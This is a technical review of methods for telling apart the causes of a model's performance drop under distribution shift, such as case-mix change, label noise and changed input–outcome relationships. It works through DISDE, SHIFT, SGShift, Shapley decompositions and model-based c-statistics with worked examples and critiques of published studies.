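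They found shifts in 98 tasks, or 9.7%. Of these, 62 were among the 242 tasks from 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted medical care. Before 2020, 36 of 768 tasks (4.7%) had shifts. Of those 36, 32 involved laboratory results, and some of these tests had only changed code, as the kidney tests had. The other 4 were among the 368 diagnosis and procedure tasks.

Ji and colleagues also ran the usual comparison, which tests whether the old model does worse in the later year than in its own. It detected 72 shifts, but only 37 of them were among the 98.

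| | New model better on later data | No shift found on later data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's score fell | 37 | 35 |
| No fall detected | 61 | 877 |

A team that retrained whenever the old model's score fell significantly would have retrained 35 times without a demonstrated benefit and missed 61 of the 98 cases where retraining helped. The right-hand column may include real shifts that were too small to pass the tests.

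One of the 35 false alarms concerned prothrombin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. The 2017 model for abnormally long times had a lower AUC in 2018 than in 2017, but the 2018 model did about as badly on the 2018 data, so retraining would have gained almost nothing. Ji and colleagues suggest random fluctuation or noise as the cause.

Colonoscopies in 2020 illustrate the opposite error. The 2019 model had a higher AUC in 2020 than in 2019, so the usual comparison showed no problem. Yet the 2020 model did much better than the 2019 model on the same data. The outcome had become easier to predict, and the 2019 model had achieved only part of the possible improvement.

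Ji and colleagues attribute this shift to the share of people having a colonoscopy falling from 1.2% to 0.8%. That drop can't be the whole explanation, because a change in the base rate alone leaves the best ranking of patients the same. The pandemic probably also changed which patients had colonoscopies, since hospitals were postponing routine care.

The choice of inputs can change the apparent decline without changing the need to retrain. For new diagnoses of headache, Ji and colleagues trained pairs of models with different inputs and reported these AUCs:

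| Inputs | 2019 model in 2019 | 2019 model in 2020 | 2020 model in 2020 | Fall | Gain from new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past 30 days | 0.6377 | 0.6160 | 0.6335 | 0.0217 | 0.0175 |
| Past 365 days | 0.6844 | 0.6777 | 0.6915 | 0.0067 | 0.0138 |
| Demographics, month and recent drugs | 0.5977 | 0.5812 | 0.6064 | 0.0165 | 0.0252 |

With a full year of history instead of 30 days, the old model's AUC fell by less than a third as much. The gain from a new model was still about four-fifths as large as with 30 days, so judging by the fall in AUC alone would overstate how much the longer history helped.

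The permutation test treats the two trained models as fixed, so it accounts for chance in the choice of test patients but not in the choice of training patients. A new model may be better because its training sample happened to be larger or more informative. Training several models for each year, on different samples of the same size, would show how much models differ when only the training sample changes.

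### Subgroups found by looking for losses

Ji and colleagues also report that 93.0% of the tasks had at least one subgroup affected by a shift, although only 9.7% showed a shift in the whole population. A change can harm a small group without showing up in the average, but the 93.0% is hard to interpret because of how they found the subgroups.

They first marked each later case in which the old model had a higher loss than the new one. They then trained a decision tree to predict these marks from the patient's inputs and outcome. The tree defined the subgroup, and they tested for a shift inside it using other patients.

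Including the outcome causes a serious problem. If the new model gives a patient a higher probability than the old one did, it has the lower loss when the outcome occurs and the higher loss when it doesn't. So anyone who knows the outcome and both forecasts can pick out the cases where the new model did better, even if it is no better overall. These are the positive cases whose forecasts went up and the negative cases whose forecasts went down. Within this group, the new model correctly ranks every pair that the old one ranked correctly, so its AUC can't be lower.

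An extreme example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose two kinds of patient, A and B, are equally common, and each has a 0.5 probability of the outcome in both years. The old model forecasts 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and the new one forecasts 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Both models are useless, with an AUC of 0.5. But in a subgroup made up of the A patients who had the outcome and the B patients who did not, the new model's AUC is 1 and the old model's is 0. Among the remaining patients, the two AUCs are reversed.

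A decision tree only approximates such a subgroup. Testing on other patients guards against patterns that arose by chance in the first sample, but not against this problem, because the same rule works on any sample. Ji and colleagues chose decision trees because, in trials on the five most common diagnoses, they found 14 affected subgroups with decision trees and none with logistic regression or random forests.

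Using the outcome to define subgroups had a sensible motive. If doctors start screening for a cancer at age 45 instead of 50, an old model will miss cancers found in people aged 45 to 50, and the affected subgroup is people of that age who have cancer. But a hospital can't use this subgroup when it makes predictions, because it doesn't yet know who has cancer. It could instead use everyone aged 45 to 50. Defining the subgroup by inputs alone would also avoid the problem in the example.

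A useful control would be to run the whole search on two models trained on different patients from the same year, when there is no shift to find. Ji and colleagues ran a partial version of this control for one outcome, training in self-care. The losses of two 2016 models differed less than those of a 2015 and a 2016 model, so the change between years was more than training noise. But this doesn't show how often the subgroup search would find a shift when there is none, so the 93% is not a reliable estimate of how common subgroup shifts are.

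### Four measures of how a model ages

Iovine and colleagues propose four numbers to summarise the matrix. The last column gives their values for the year-1 model in the invented example.

| Metric | Definition | Year-1 model |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer ratio | A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ), capped at 1 | 0.99, 0.98 and 0.91 in years 2 to 4 |
| Adaptation score | Average score on the next n periods, divided by the average score of the models trained in those periods | 0.96 |
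| Stability horizon | Number of periods until the last one in which the transfer ratio is at least δ | 2 years, for δ = 0.95 |
| Drift horizon | Number of periods until the accumulated change in the model's own score exceeds λ | 3 years, for ε = 0.02 and λ = 0.15 |

The first three compare models within a column. The stability horizon depends on the last period that meets the threshold, so if a model misses the threshold for a year and then recovers, its horizon still includes that year.

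In the yearbook example from the first section, an adaptation score of about 0.90 put the reference models at roughly 86%, so difficulty accounted for about 13 of the 22 points lost. That split is sensitive to rounding, since a score of 0.88 would put the reference models at 87.5% and 0.92 would put them at 83.7%.

It also depends on the kind of model. The example comes from a system that combines learned image features with a classifier for data streams. Iovine and colleagues also tested ordinary training, where the lowest later accuracy was 70.3% and the lowest adaptation score was 73.1%. If both figures come from the same training year, the reference models averaged about 96% accuracy, so most of that loss was recoverable.

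The drift horizon brings back the problem that the other metrics avoid. It starts from S₀ = 0 and adds up changes in the old model's raw accuracy:

S_h = max(0, S_{h−1} + |A(t, t+h) − A(t, t)| − ε)

Here ε is an allowance for small fluctuations, and the drift horizon is the first h for which S_h exceeds λ. In the invented example, the sum is 0 in year 2, 0.09 in year 3 and 0.17 in year 4, above the threshold of 0.15. More than half of the year 4 total comes from year 3, when even a new model had an accuracy of only 81%. Because the formula uses the absolute change, the sum can also cross the threshold when a model's accuracy rises.

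Using the gap to the reference model, A(t+h, t+h) − A(t, t+h), instead of the change in raw accuracy would remove the effect of difficulty, and the sum would then be only 0.06 by year 4. Iovine and colleagues describe the drift horizon as the point where a decline becomes statistically significant, but they set λ by hand, so the false-alarm rate for crossing it is unknown.

On satellite images, they report average drift horizons of 6.0 to 6.7 years for six training methods and suggest a common limit of about six years, after which adaptation becomes ineffective. But they followed each model for at most six years and recorded a 7 if it never crossed the threshold. For the method whose yearly results they list, eight of the ten values were 7. So an average above six means most models had not crossed the threshold when the data ended. One method kept only 43% of the reference accuracy on average,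 yet its drift horizon was 6.3 years.

Capping the transfer ratio at 1 biases its average downward. If two models are equally good, the ratio should land above 1 about as often as below it, but the cap lowers only the values above 1. If the uncapped ratio has a standard deviation of 4%, the average capped ratio would be about 0.984 instead of 1. Wild-Time's code, which Iovine and colleagues used, scores each year's own model on a tenth of that year's cases. For the yearbook portraits, that is an average of about 40 pictures a year. An accuracy of 95% on 40 pictures has a standard error of 3.4 points. The average adaptation scores on this dataset were between 96% and 98%, so if the cap applies to single years, it could explain much of the apparent loss.

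The cap also hides weak reference models. In the Wild-Time readmission task, the old model's accuracy was 1.07 times the mixed model's. Capping that ratio at 1 would make the two models look tied and the reference look adequate. It is better to keep the uncapped values, because a ratio well above 1 is a warning that the reference can't be used to measure the best achievable performance.

### Sample size, old data and model type

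If each model in a matrix trains on all the data so far, later models have more data as well as newer data, so a column mixes the effects of amount and age. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) separated these effects by training three models at each date in six sources of medical data. One trained on the full history, another on only the last four periods, and the third on a random sample of the full history, the same size as the four-period set. Comparing the full-history model with the random-sample model shows the effect of the amount of data, and comparing the random-sample model with the four-period model shows the effect of its age.

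In the national COVID-19 data, with 941,140 cases, the models trained on recent data did best at every model age. Cutting the full history to a smaller sample made little difference, so these models had enough data and benefited from it being recent. In a regional COVID-19 dataset with only 35,293 cases, training on the full history worked best, and the recent data and the smaller sample did about equally badly, so the amount of data mattered more than its age. Models of intensive-care deaths, of deaths among people waiting for a liver transplant, and of chest X-rays showed the same pattern once they had aged.

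The lung cancer results show how old data can protect a model. In 1988, American cancer registries introduced new codes for how far a tumour had spread, then dropped them in 2003. Models trained only on recent years relied on the codes, and their AUC fell sharply when the codes disappeared. Models also trained on patients from before 1988 avoided the fall, even when Zhou and colleagues limited them to the same number of cases. Both kinds of model were tested on the same patients after 2003, so those patients can't have been too hard to predict. The models trained only on recent years did worse because they depended on codes that were no longer recorded.

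Zhou and colleagues also found that the best type of model can change as models age. When data from all years were shuffled together, as is usual, a neural network predicted lung cancer survival slightly better than logistic regression (AUC 0.898 against 0.894). Once the models were more than about four years old, logistic regression was better. In the national COVID-19 data, the change came after seven months. A team that expects to retrain its model rarely may therefore do better with the simpler type, though the more complex models kept their lead in some other datasets.

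Choosing a model's settings can also add to its age, because developers often set aside their newest data to compare settings and train on the older data. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that models did better when the set-aside cases were drawn at random from the whole training period, partly because the models could then train on data closer to the test period. If an old model loses its newest months of training data this way and the reference model doesn't, the matrix will overstate the effect of the shift. The simplest solution is to set data aside in the same way for both models.

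Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, used matrices to compare how well different types of neural network keep their accuracy over time. For the yearbook portraits, they trained 21 models on all the data up to each year. They define decay as a model's average score on the last year of its training data minus its average score on later years. A convolutional network, which detects patterns in small regions of an image, fell 13.7 points, from 92.7% to 79.0%. A small network with no structure specific to images fell 7.1 points, from 69.4% to 62.3%. They conclude that the models most accurate in their own period degrade fastest, because the details they rely on, such as hairstyles, go out of date.

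The decay figures are weak evidence for that, though it may be true. Guessing would be right about half the time, and the small network started much closer to that level, so its accuracy had much less room to fall. It lost 37% of its advantage over guessing, while the convolutional network lost 32%. The convolutional network was also still 17 points more accurate on the later years, which matters more when choosing a model.

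Decay also compares scores within a row, so it includes changes in difficulty. For models trained up to 1944, average decay was between 12 and 21 points, depending on the type of network. For models trained up to 1978, it was negative for every type. One convolutional network was 85.9% accurate on portraits from 1978 and 91.4% on later ones. The 1978 portraits were probably unusually hard. None of the 21 models was more than 88.7% accurate on them, although several had reached 98% on portraits from 1944. This fits the reference accuracy of about 86% implied by the adaptation score for the years after 1970.

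Small samples add more noise. Every model's accuracy on the 1905 portraits is a multiple of 10%, as would happen if that year's test set contained two portraits and Holzinger and Colletti averaged accuracy over their five training runs. The average across years gives 1905 as much weight as any other year. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that they ran no formal significance tests and that the types of network also differed in size.

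Their matrices already contain the scores needed for a better measure. For each later year, an analyst could subtract the old model's score from the score of the model trained up to that year, then average the differences for each age of the old model. This would remove the effect of hard years like 1978, although the newer models would still have the advantage of more training data.

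## Splitting a drop into changed inputs and changed outcomes

The comparisons so far need enough later cases to train a reference model. A team may have only a few hundred recent outcomes, enough to score the deployed model but too few to train another. It can still estimate how much of the drop came from a change in the mix of cases and how much from a change in outcomes for similar cases. Cai and colleagues developed DISDE (distribution shift decomposition) for this purpose.

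### Comparing the periods on shared inputs

Let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the frequencies of inputs x in the earlier and later periods, and let R₁(x) and R₂(x) be the deployed model's average loss on cases with those inputs. The two losses can be compared only for inputs that occur in both periods. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution, in which a kind of case is common only if it is common in both periods:

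s(x) ∝ p₁(x)·p₂(x) / (p₁(x) + p₂(x))

Let E₁, E₂ and Eₛ be averages over the earlier, later and shared inputs. The change in loss is then

E₂[R₂] − E₁[R₁] = (Eₛ[R₁] − E₁[R₁]) + Eₛ[R₂ − R₁] + (E₂[R₂] − Eₛ[R₂])

The middle term, the conditional term, holds the inputs fixed and changes only the outcomes. The first and last terms change only the inputs. The first is large if the cases common to both periods were already hard for the model, and the last is large if the model does badly on cases that used to be rare or absent.

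The estimate takes four steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict, from the inputs alone, which period a case comes from. Let π(x) be its probability for the later period.
2. If the two samples are the same size, weight each earlier case by π(x) and each later case by 1 − π(x). Otherwise, divide both weights by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)), where α is the later period's share of all the cases.
3. Calculate the model's weighted average loss in each period. These two figures estimate Eₛ[R₁] and Eₛ[R₂].
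4. Put them between the two ordinary averages and subtract each figure from the next.

Cases that are harder for the classifier to classify get larger weights. Step 1 doesn't use outcomes, so the later outcomes are needed only to compute the average loss.

Suppose a lender's model had no students among its earlier applicants, and students now make up 30% of them.

| | Employees | Self-employed | Students | Average error |
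|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier applicants | 60% | 40% | 0% | |
| Share of later applicants | 30% | 40% | 30% | |
| Classifier's probability of "later" | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | |
| Share in the shared distribution | 50% | 50% | 0% | |
| Earlier error | 5% | 15% | – | 9% (10% on shared inputs) |
| Later error | 10% | 20% | 40% | 23% (15% on shared inputs) |

Error rose by 14 points, from 9% to 23%. The four averages are 9%, 10%, 15% and 23%, so the terms, which are the differences between successive averages, are 1, 5 and 8 points. Changed inputs account for the first and third terms, or nine points of the rise, and changed outcomes among employees and the self-employed account for the other five.

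The method works for any loss that is an average over cases, such as the error rate or the Brier score. It does not apply directly to F1 or AUC.

### Employment in West Virginia and Maryland

Cai and colleagues trained a model on 2018 census records from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland.

| Term | Points of accuracy lost | Standard error |
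|---|---|---|
| Earlier inputs to shared inputs | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Changed outcomes on shared inputs | 6.29 | 0.97 |
| Shared inputs to later inputs | 1.35 | 0.68 |

Three-quarters of the loss is in the conditional term. Cai and colleagues knew the cause because they had created the shift by leaving education out of the inputs. People in Maryland have more education on average, and education affects employment. So people with the same recorded inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states.

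Suppose a model predicts whether people have jobs without using their education. Among people with the same recorded inputs, 80% of graduates and 40% of others have jobs in both states. In the first state, 20% of these people are graduates, so 48% have jobs and the best guess is "no job". In the second, 60% are graduates, so 64% have jobs and the old guess is right only 36% of the time. Retraining on the second state would raise accuracy there to 64%. Adding education to the model would raise it to 72%, even if the model were trained only on outcomes from the first state.

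Cai and colleagues did the same with the real data. After they added education and retrained on West Virginia, the model was 70% accurate in Maryland. They did not report how well a model trained in Maryland without education would have done, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 6.29 points ordinary retraining could have recovered.

Unrecorded variables like this are common in tables of personal or business records. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts such data with images, where people label the same content consistently and most shifts are in the inputs. So a large conditional term in tabular data is a reason to look for a missing column before concluding that people's behaviour has changed.

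Cai and colleagues also tested the method on two input shifts they created. In one test, the training data included only people aged 25 or under, and accuracy fell by about 17 points on the general population. DISDE attributed 17.21 points to the last term and almost nothing to the other two. In the other test, young people were over-represented in the training data, and DISDE attributed 2.03 of the 7.45 points lost to the first term. Reweighting the existing training data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80% in this case.

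### Satellite images and the choice of inputs

With images, the period classifier usually works on features extracted by a neural network, and the choice of network can change how the drop is split between changed inputs and changed outcomes. Cai and colleagues compared two models on the WILDS land-use images, one with ordinary training and one trained with DANN, a method that trains a network to extract features that look alike in both periods.

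| Term | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier to shared features | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Changed outcomes on shared features | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Shared to later features | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Total accuracy lost | 7.40 | 7.03 |

DANN reduced the loss from changed features from 7.4 points to 1.7, as its designers intended, but the conditional term rose by almost as much. With DANN, images with similar features had different labels in the two periods, perhaps because it had discarded details that distinguished them. The photographs and labels were the same for both models, so the conditional term depends on the model's features as well as on changes in the world.

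For the ordinary model, the whole loss came from changed inputs, but this doesn't show whether retraining would help. In the WILDS comparison, a model trained partly on later images recovered about two-thirds of a similar fall, and the rest may have come from images that were harder for any such model. The input terms, like the conditional term, can include both loss that retraining would recover and loss that it wouldn't.

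### Noise and a changed relationship in the same term

The conditional term combines a change in best achievable error with a change in excess error:

Eₛ[R₂ − R₁] = Eₛ[Best₂ − Best₁] + Eₛ[Excess₂ − Excess₁]

DISDE estimates only their sum. In worlds N and S from the opening example, kinds A and B stay equally common, so the period classifier can do no better than chance. In each world, both input terms are zero and the conditional term is 20 points.

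| Change in error, in points | World N, A and B | World S, A | World S, B | World S, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable error | +20 | −10 | +30 | +10 |
| Excess error | 0 | 0 | +20 | +10 |
| Conditional term | +20 | −10 | +50 | +20 |

Retraining would help only in world S. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes a procedure for checking credit-risk models. It tests whether a changed mix of borrowers or an input shift explains a decline, then attributes the remainder to "intrinsic model degradation". The procedure doesn't account for world N, where it would attribute the decline to a fault in the model even though no other model could do better.

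More sensitive tests for conditional shift have the same limit. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) trains two classifiers to tell the periods apart, one using the inputs and the other using the inputs and the outcome. The reduction in log loss from adding the outcome measures how much P(Y | X) has changed. It would be about 0.03 in world N and 0.09 in world S, so the test would correctly report a change in both. In Oda's experiments, the test detected both a changed labelling rule and random corruption of 10% of the labels.

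### A small refit, with SGShift as an example

A team with too few labels to train a new model may still have enough to correct the old one. In the two worlds, 200 later cases would be enough, 100 from A and 100 from B. The share of positive outcomes would differ between A and B by about 60 points in world S. In world N, the expected difference is zero, with a standard error of 6.5 points. So few cases are enough only because the analyst already knows which input to examine.

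Recalibration helps equally in both worlds, so it would not separate them on its own, but it provides a useful baseline. If the old model's probabilities were correct and label errors then increased uniformly across all cases, the new probabilities would depend only on the old forecasts, and recalibration would capture the whole change. If a correction that also uses the inputs does better on held-out later cases, uniform noise can't be the full explanation. The team should also try the same correction on earlier data, because the model may have had the flaw it fixes from the start.

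SGShift, from Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, automates the search for the inputs to correct. For a yes-or-no outcome, it keeps the old model's log odds h(x) and adds a weighted sum of the inputs:

later log odds = h(x) + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δₖxₖ

It fits the weights δ to the later data with a penalty on their total size, which sets most of them to exactly zero. If the true correction involves *a* of *K* candidate inputs, the squared error of the estimated weights shrinks roughly as *a*·log(*K*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of later labels. For a given error, the number of labels needed therefore grows slowly with the number of candidates, but in proportion to the number of inputs that need correcting. One variant adds a second correction, shared by both periods, to account for flaws the old model already had. Another adds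 synthetic copies of the inputs that carry no information about the outcome, and selects an input only if it does clearly better than its copy.

Lyu and colleagues tested the variant with synthetic copies on hospital data after changing the effect of selected inputs. With 100 later cases, it identified over half of those inputs while wrongly selecting 5% of the others. With 500 cases, it identified over 85%. In three sets of real health data, SGShift's corrections recovered 90% of the lost performance using fewer than a third of the inputs. Reweighting for input shift recovered at most 15%.

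A correction that improves accuracy on new cases is evidence of excess error, but the selected inputs don't identify the cause of that error. Suppose a symptom raises the chance of a diagnosis from 10% to 60%, a difference of 2.6 in log odds. If 20% of diagnoses are then recorded wrongly at random, the recorded chances become 26% and 56%, a difference of 1.3. SGShift could give the symptom a negative correction even though its true effect hasn't changed.

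This matters for Lyu and colleagues' main real example, which compares COVID-19 hospitalisations before and after the Omicron variant arrived. The top-ranked input was respiratory failure, with a negative correction. Lyu and colleagues connect this to Omicron's weaker ability to infect lung cells. That is plausible, but noisier records would also have weakened the association. Uniform noise would weaken all strong predictors, though, so a decline confined to respiratory symptoms would favour the medical explanation. Lyu and colleagues leave the separation of label and measurement changes to future work.

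If the refit fails, relabelling a sample from each period can show whether label errors increased. If label errors did not increase, the outcome may have become less predictable, or the change may be too complicated for a small correction to capture.

### Finding the affected subgroups with SHIFT

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a procedure called SHIFT to find groups in which a model's loss has risen a lot. The analyst first chooses the smallest group and the smallest rise in loss that matter. SHIFT uses part of the data to predict the model's loss for given inputs in each period. To test for outcome shift, it selects the group whose predicted rise in loss is above the chosen minimum, then tests that group on the remaining data. It has a similar test for input shift. SHIFT defines groups by inputs alone, so it avoids the problem with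 the insurance-claims search in the previous section, which also used the outcome to define groups.

A second stage looks for variables that could explain the change. SHIFT reports a variable if the test fails to reject it as an explanation. Small samples make rejection less likely, so a team with little data may get a long list of mostly irrelevant variables. The first stage, by contrast, can miss real shifts. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each distribution, it detected a real outcome shift 56% of the time, compared with 26% for the best alternative.

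SHIFT does not distinguish noise from a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes either, because it defines outcome shift by the rise in expected loss. It can report a subgroup even when noise has increased equally for everyone. If 10% of labels become wrong at random, error rises by nine percentage points in a subgroup where it was 5%, but by only four in one where it was 30%. With a threshold of five points, SHIFT would report only the subgroup where the model had been more accurate.

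Locating the loss can still sometimes settle the question. For a yes-or-no outcome, if the model is wrong more than half the time in a group defined by inputs, reversing its predictions there would do better, so some of its error must be excess error relative to the recorded labels. In world S, the model is wrong on 60% of the Bs, so a refit would help. An error rate below 50% doesn't by itself show whether a refit would help.

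Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model of public health insurance coverage whose accuracy fell 13.7 points when it was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. Accuracy fell 19.4 points in a subgroup covering half of the Louisiana data, and SHIFT's second stage pointed to demographic variables. Updating the model only for that subgroup and those variables raised AUC from 0.692 to 0.748, while retraining on everything raised it to 0.730. The intervals for the two updates overlap, so it is uncertain whether the targeted update is better. But both improvements show that part of the loss could be recovered, which the subgroup test alone could not show.

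In a second case, a readmission model lost 6.1 points of accuracy when it moved between hospitals. SHIFT pointed to the number of emergency visits as a source of both input and outcome shift, and Singh and colleagues found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected the difference, the test for input shift no longer showed a significant loss. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that retraining after a data fault fits the model to the corrupted data.

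### Shapley values over a causal graph

DISDE treats all the inputs as one block. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides the change in loss among as many causes as the analyst can specify. The analyst draws a causal graph, which might show that age affects vital signs and that both affect the risk of death. The graph splits the joint distribution into one mechanism for each variable, which is that variable's distribution given its direct causes. Reweighting the earlier data estimates what the model's loss would be if only some of the mechanisms had changed. Each mechanism's share of the change is its Shapley value, which is the loss added by changing that mechanism, averaged over every order in which the mechanisms could change. The shares sum to the total change in loss.

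The same limit appears exactly in a simple linear model. Suppose Y = θX plus noise with variance σ², the deployed model predicts φX, and X has mean zero and variance 1 in both periods. The model's average squared error is then (θ − φ)² + σ². If φ and θ are both 1 at first and θ then rises to 2, the error rises by 1. If θ stays at 1 and the noise variance rises from 1 to 2, the error also rises by 1. The decomposition attributes the whole rise to the mechanism for Y given X in both cases, but retraining would remove all of it in the first case and none in the second. Zhang and colleagues give formulas for changes in the mean of X and in θ, with the noise held fixed.

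The attribution also depends on the graph. If a disease causes symptoms and becomes rarer, the method attributes the change to the disease's base rate when the graph's arrow runs from disease to symptoms, but splits it between how common the symptoms are and the chance of disease given symptoms when the arrow is reversed. Data from the two periods generally can't show which graph is right. The method also assumes that the analyst has recorded every variable in the graph, so it would not have identified education as the cause in the Maryland example.

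When the graph is reasonable, the extra detail can help a team with few labels. Zhang and colleagues removed many older patients from the midwestern training data for a model that predicts intensive-care deaths, then moved the model to the South, where they had only 250 patients. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in Brier score to age. Adding older midwestern patients to the training data reduced the rise by 36.6% and worked better than retraining on the southern patients, either alone or with the original data.

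### Few shared inputs and unstable weights

In the lending example, the last term, for changed inputs, was eight points, mostly because of students. But the earlier data included no students, so nobody can tell whether their chance of default has changed. Chen and Xia prove that when later inputs never occurred before, the earlier data place no limit on what P(Y | X) was for them, so the usual measures of conditional shift could take any value. DISDE avoids the undefined comparison by leaving such cases out of its conditional term, but SHIFT and the Shapley method need an estimate of the earlier loss for all of the later inputs.

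Chen and Xia's alternative pairs each earlier case with nearby later ones and compares their outcome distributions. This works even when the two periods share no inputs, but it can indicate a conditional shift when the labeling rule has not changed. In the example by Hinder and colleagues from the first section, the label depends on whether two numbers have the same sign. The natural pairing there changes the first number from negative to positive but keeps the sign of the second, so the cases in every pair have opposite labels.

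When inputs from the two periods overlap little, Oda's measure can miss a change in outcomes. With equal samples from each period, the information the inputs give about the period and the extra information the outcome gives can't add up to more than ln 2, or 0.69. If the inputs provide 0.60, the outcome can add at most 0.09, however much the outcomes have changed, so a small conditional part is inconclusive.

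Weights become unstable before overlap disappears. Suppose a kind of case rises from 0.1% of the inputs to 10%. A sample of 5,000 earlier cases would include about five of this kind, and an analyst would have to count each one 100 times to match the later inputs. One unusual example could then change the result. Zhang and colleagues, who use ratios like this as weights, report some variance in them. DISDE's weights stay between 0 and 1 when the samples are equal in size, so no single case can count for so much.

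Bounded weights can still leave few useful cases. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of how many remain. If 20 of 500 later cases have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0.01, the effective sample size is about 31. With an error rate of 20%, the standard error is then about seven percentage points, which is larger than the conditional term in the Maryland example.

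The period classifier also needs checking. Its average probability for the later period should match that period's share of the data, and the weighted samples should have similar inputs. If the samples still differ in age, for example, DISDE will count some of the effect of age as a change in outcomes. Cai and colleagues score each case with a classifier that was not trained on it and repeat the calculation on resampled data to get standard errors.

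## Using predicted risks to set the expected performance

Medical researchers often have to judge a model on a few hundred patients from a new hospital or a later year. They usually report AUC, which DISDE does not decompose directly. To allow for a change in the patients, they instead calculate the AUC the model would have if its predicted risks for the new patients were all correct. If the real AUC is about the same, the model ranks patients as well as its predictions imply it should, and any fall since the earlier period comes from a change in case mix, the spread of risk among the people being scored.

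These researchers call AUC the c-statistic, or c, short for concordance. It measures how often the model ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who didn't. When patients' risks are close together, even correct predictions give a low c, because many lower-risk patients have the outcome and many higher-risk patients don't.

### The model-based c-statistic

Let pᵢ be the predicted risk of patient i. If the predictions are right, the probability that patient i has the outcome and patient j doesn't is pᵢ(1 − pⱼ). The model-based c weights every pair by this probability:

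model-based c = Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)·s(i, j) / Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

Both sums run over all ordered pairs of different patients. The score s(i, j) is 1 if pᵢ is higher than pⱼ, one half if they are equal and 0 if pᵢ is lower. The formula doesn't use the patients' outcomes.

Suppose half of the earlier patients have a risk of 0.1 and half have a risk of 0.9, while later patients have risks of 0.4 and 0.6. The model predicts all these risks correctly.

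| Patient with the outcome, patient without it | Score | Share of weight, risks 0.1 and 0.9 | Share of weight, risks 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, lower risk | 1 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Same risk | ½ | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Lower risk, higher risk | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Model-based c | | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The fall from 0.90 to 0.60 comes entirely from a change in case mix, and retraining on the same inputs would recover none of it. The base rate is 50% in both periods, so it does not explain the fall.

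*External validity of risk models* (Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg, 2010) proposed benchmarks of this kind to separate the effect of case mix from that of incorrect model coefficients. It randomly simulated outcomes from the predicted risks and scored the model on those outcomes. *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings* (van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues) later derived a formula that makes the simulation unnecessary.

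*Model-Based ROC Curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2021) shows how the model-based c, which is calculated from the predicted risks, can separate two causes of the same fall in c. In its example, a model with one normally distributed input has a c of 0.740. Halving the spread of the input lowers c to 0.641, and so does halving the input's effect on the log odds of the outcome. The model-based c also falls to 0.641 when the spread is halved, but it stays at 0.740 when the effect is halved, because the model still predicts risks using the old, stronger effect.

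With both changes together, c is 0.584 and the model-based c is 0.641. Case mix seems to account for 0.099 of the fall and the weaker effect for 0.057. But each change alone would have lowered c by 0.099, so the split depends on which one the analyst counts first, and an analyst who uses the model-based c always counts case mix first.

Simulated outcomes are still useful for judging whether a gap could be due to chance. An analyst can draw a thousand sets of outcomes from the predicted risks and calculate c for each. If the observed c is lower than nearly all the simulated values, the predictions probably don't fit the later patients.

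Sadatsafavi and colleagues applied a more elaborate test of this kind to two models of flare-ups in chronic lung disease, developed in one clinical trial and tested on 832 patients from another. The model for all flare-ups ranked the new patients less well than expected from its predictions, and the test rejected its calibration (p < 0.001). The test did not reject the calibration of the model for severe flare-ups (p = 0.20). Both models used the same inputs and were tested on the same patients, so the problem was specific to the broader outcome. Perhaps the two trials recorded mild flare-ups differently.

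### Adding a refitted model

A gap between observed and model-based c means that the predictions are wrong for the later patients, but not that retraining would improve the ranking. To find that out, the analyst fits the same kind of model, with the same inputs, to the later data and calculates its c. This is the later-period reference model again. It is more affordable here because many clinical models have only a handful of coefficients. The fall in c then splits into three parts:

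earlier c − observed c = (earlier c − model-based c) + (model-based c − refitted c) + (refitted c − observed c)

If the model was well calibrated in the earlier period, the first bracket is the effect of case mix. The middle bracket is positive when the inputs predict the outcome less strongly than the old model assumes, and refitting can't restore that strength. The last bracket is the loss in ranking performance that refitting would recover.

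Random label errors affect only the middle bracket. They pull every recorded risk towards one half but leave the order unchanged, so the old ranking is still the best. Flipping 10% of the labels in the example with risks of 0.1 and 0.9 changes the recorded risks to 0.18 and 0.82. Observed and refitted c are then both 0.82, while the model-based c is still 0.90.

Suppose instead that the labels are correct but the outcome now depends on a different input, which agrees with the old one for 90% of patients. When the old model predicts a risk of 0.9, patients' average risk is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, which is again 0.82. The old model's c is the same as with noisy labels, but a refitted model can use the other input and reach a c of 0.90.

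| Later period | Observed c | Model-based c | Refitted c |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Narrower case mix, risks of 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10% of labels flipped at random | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Less predictable outcome, true risks of 0.18 and 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Outcome depends on a different recorded input | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
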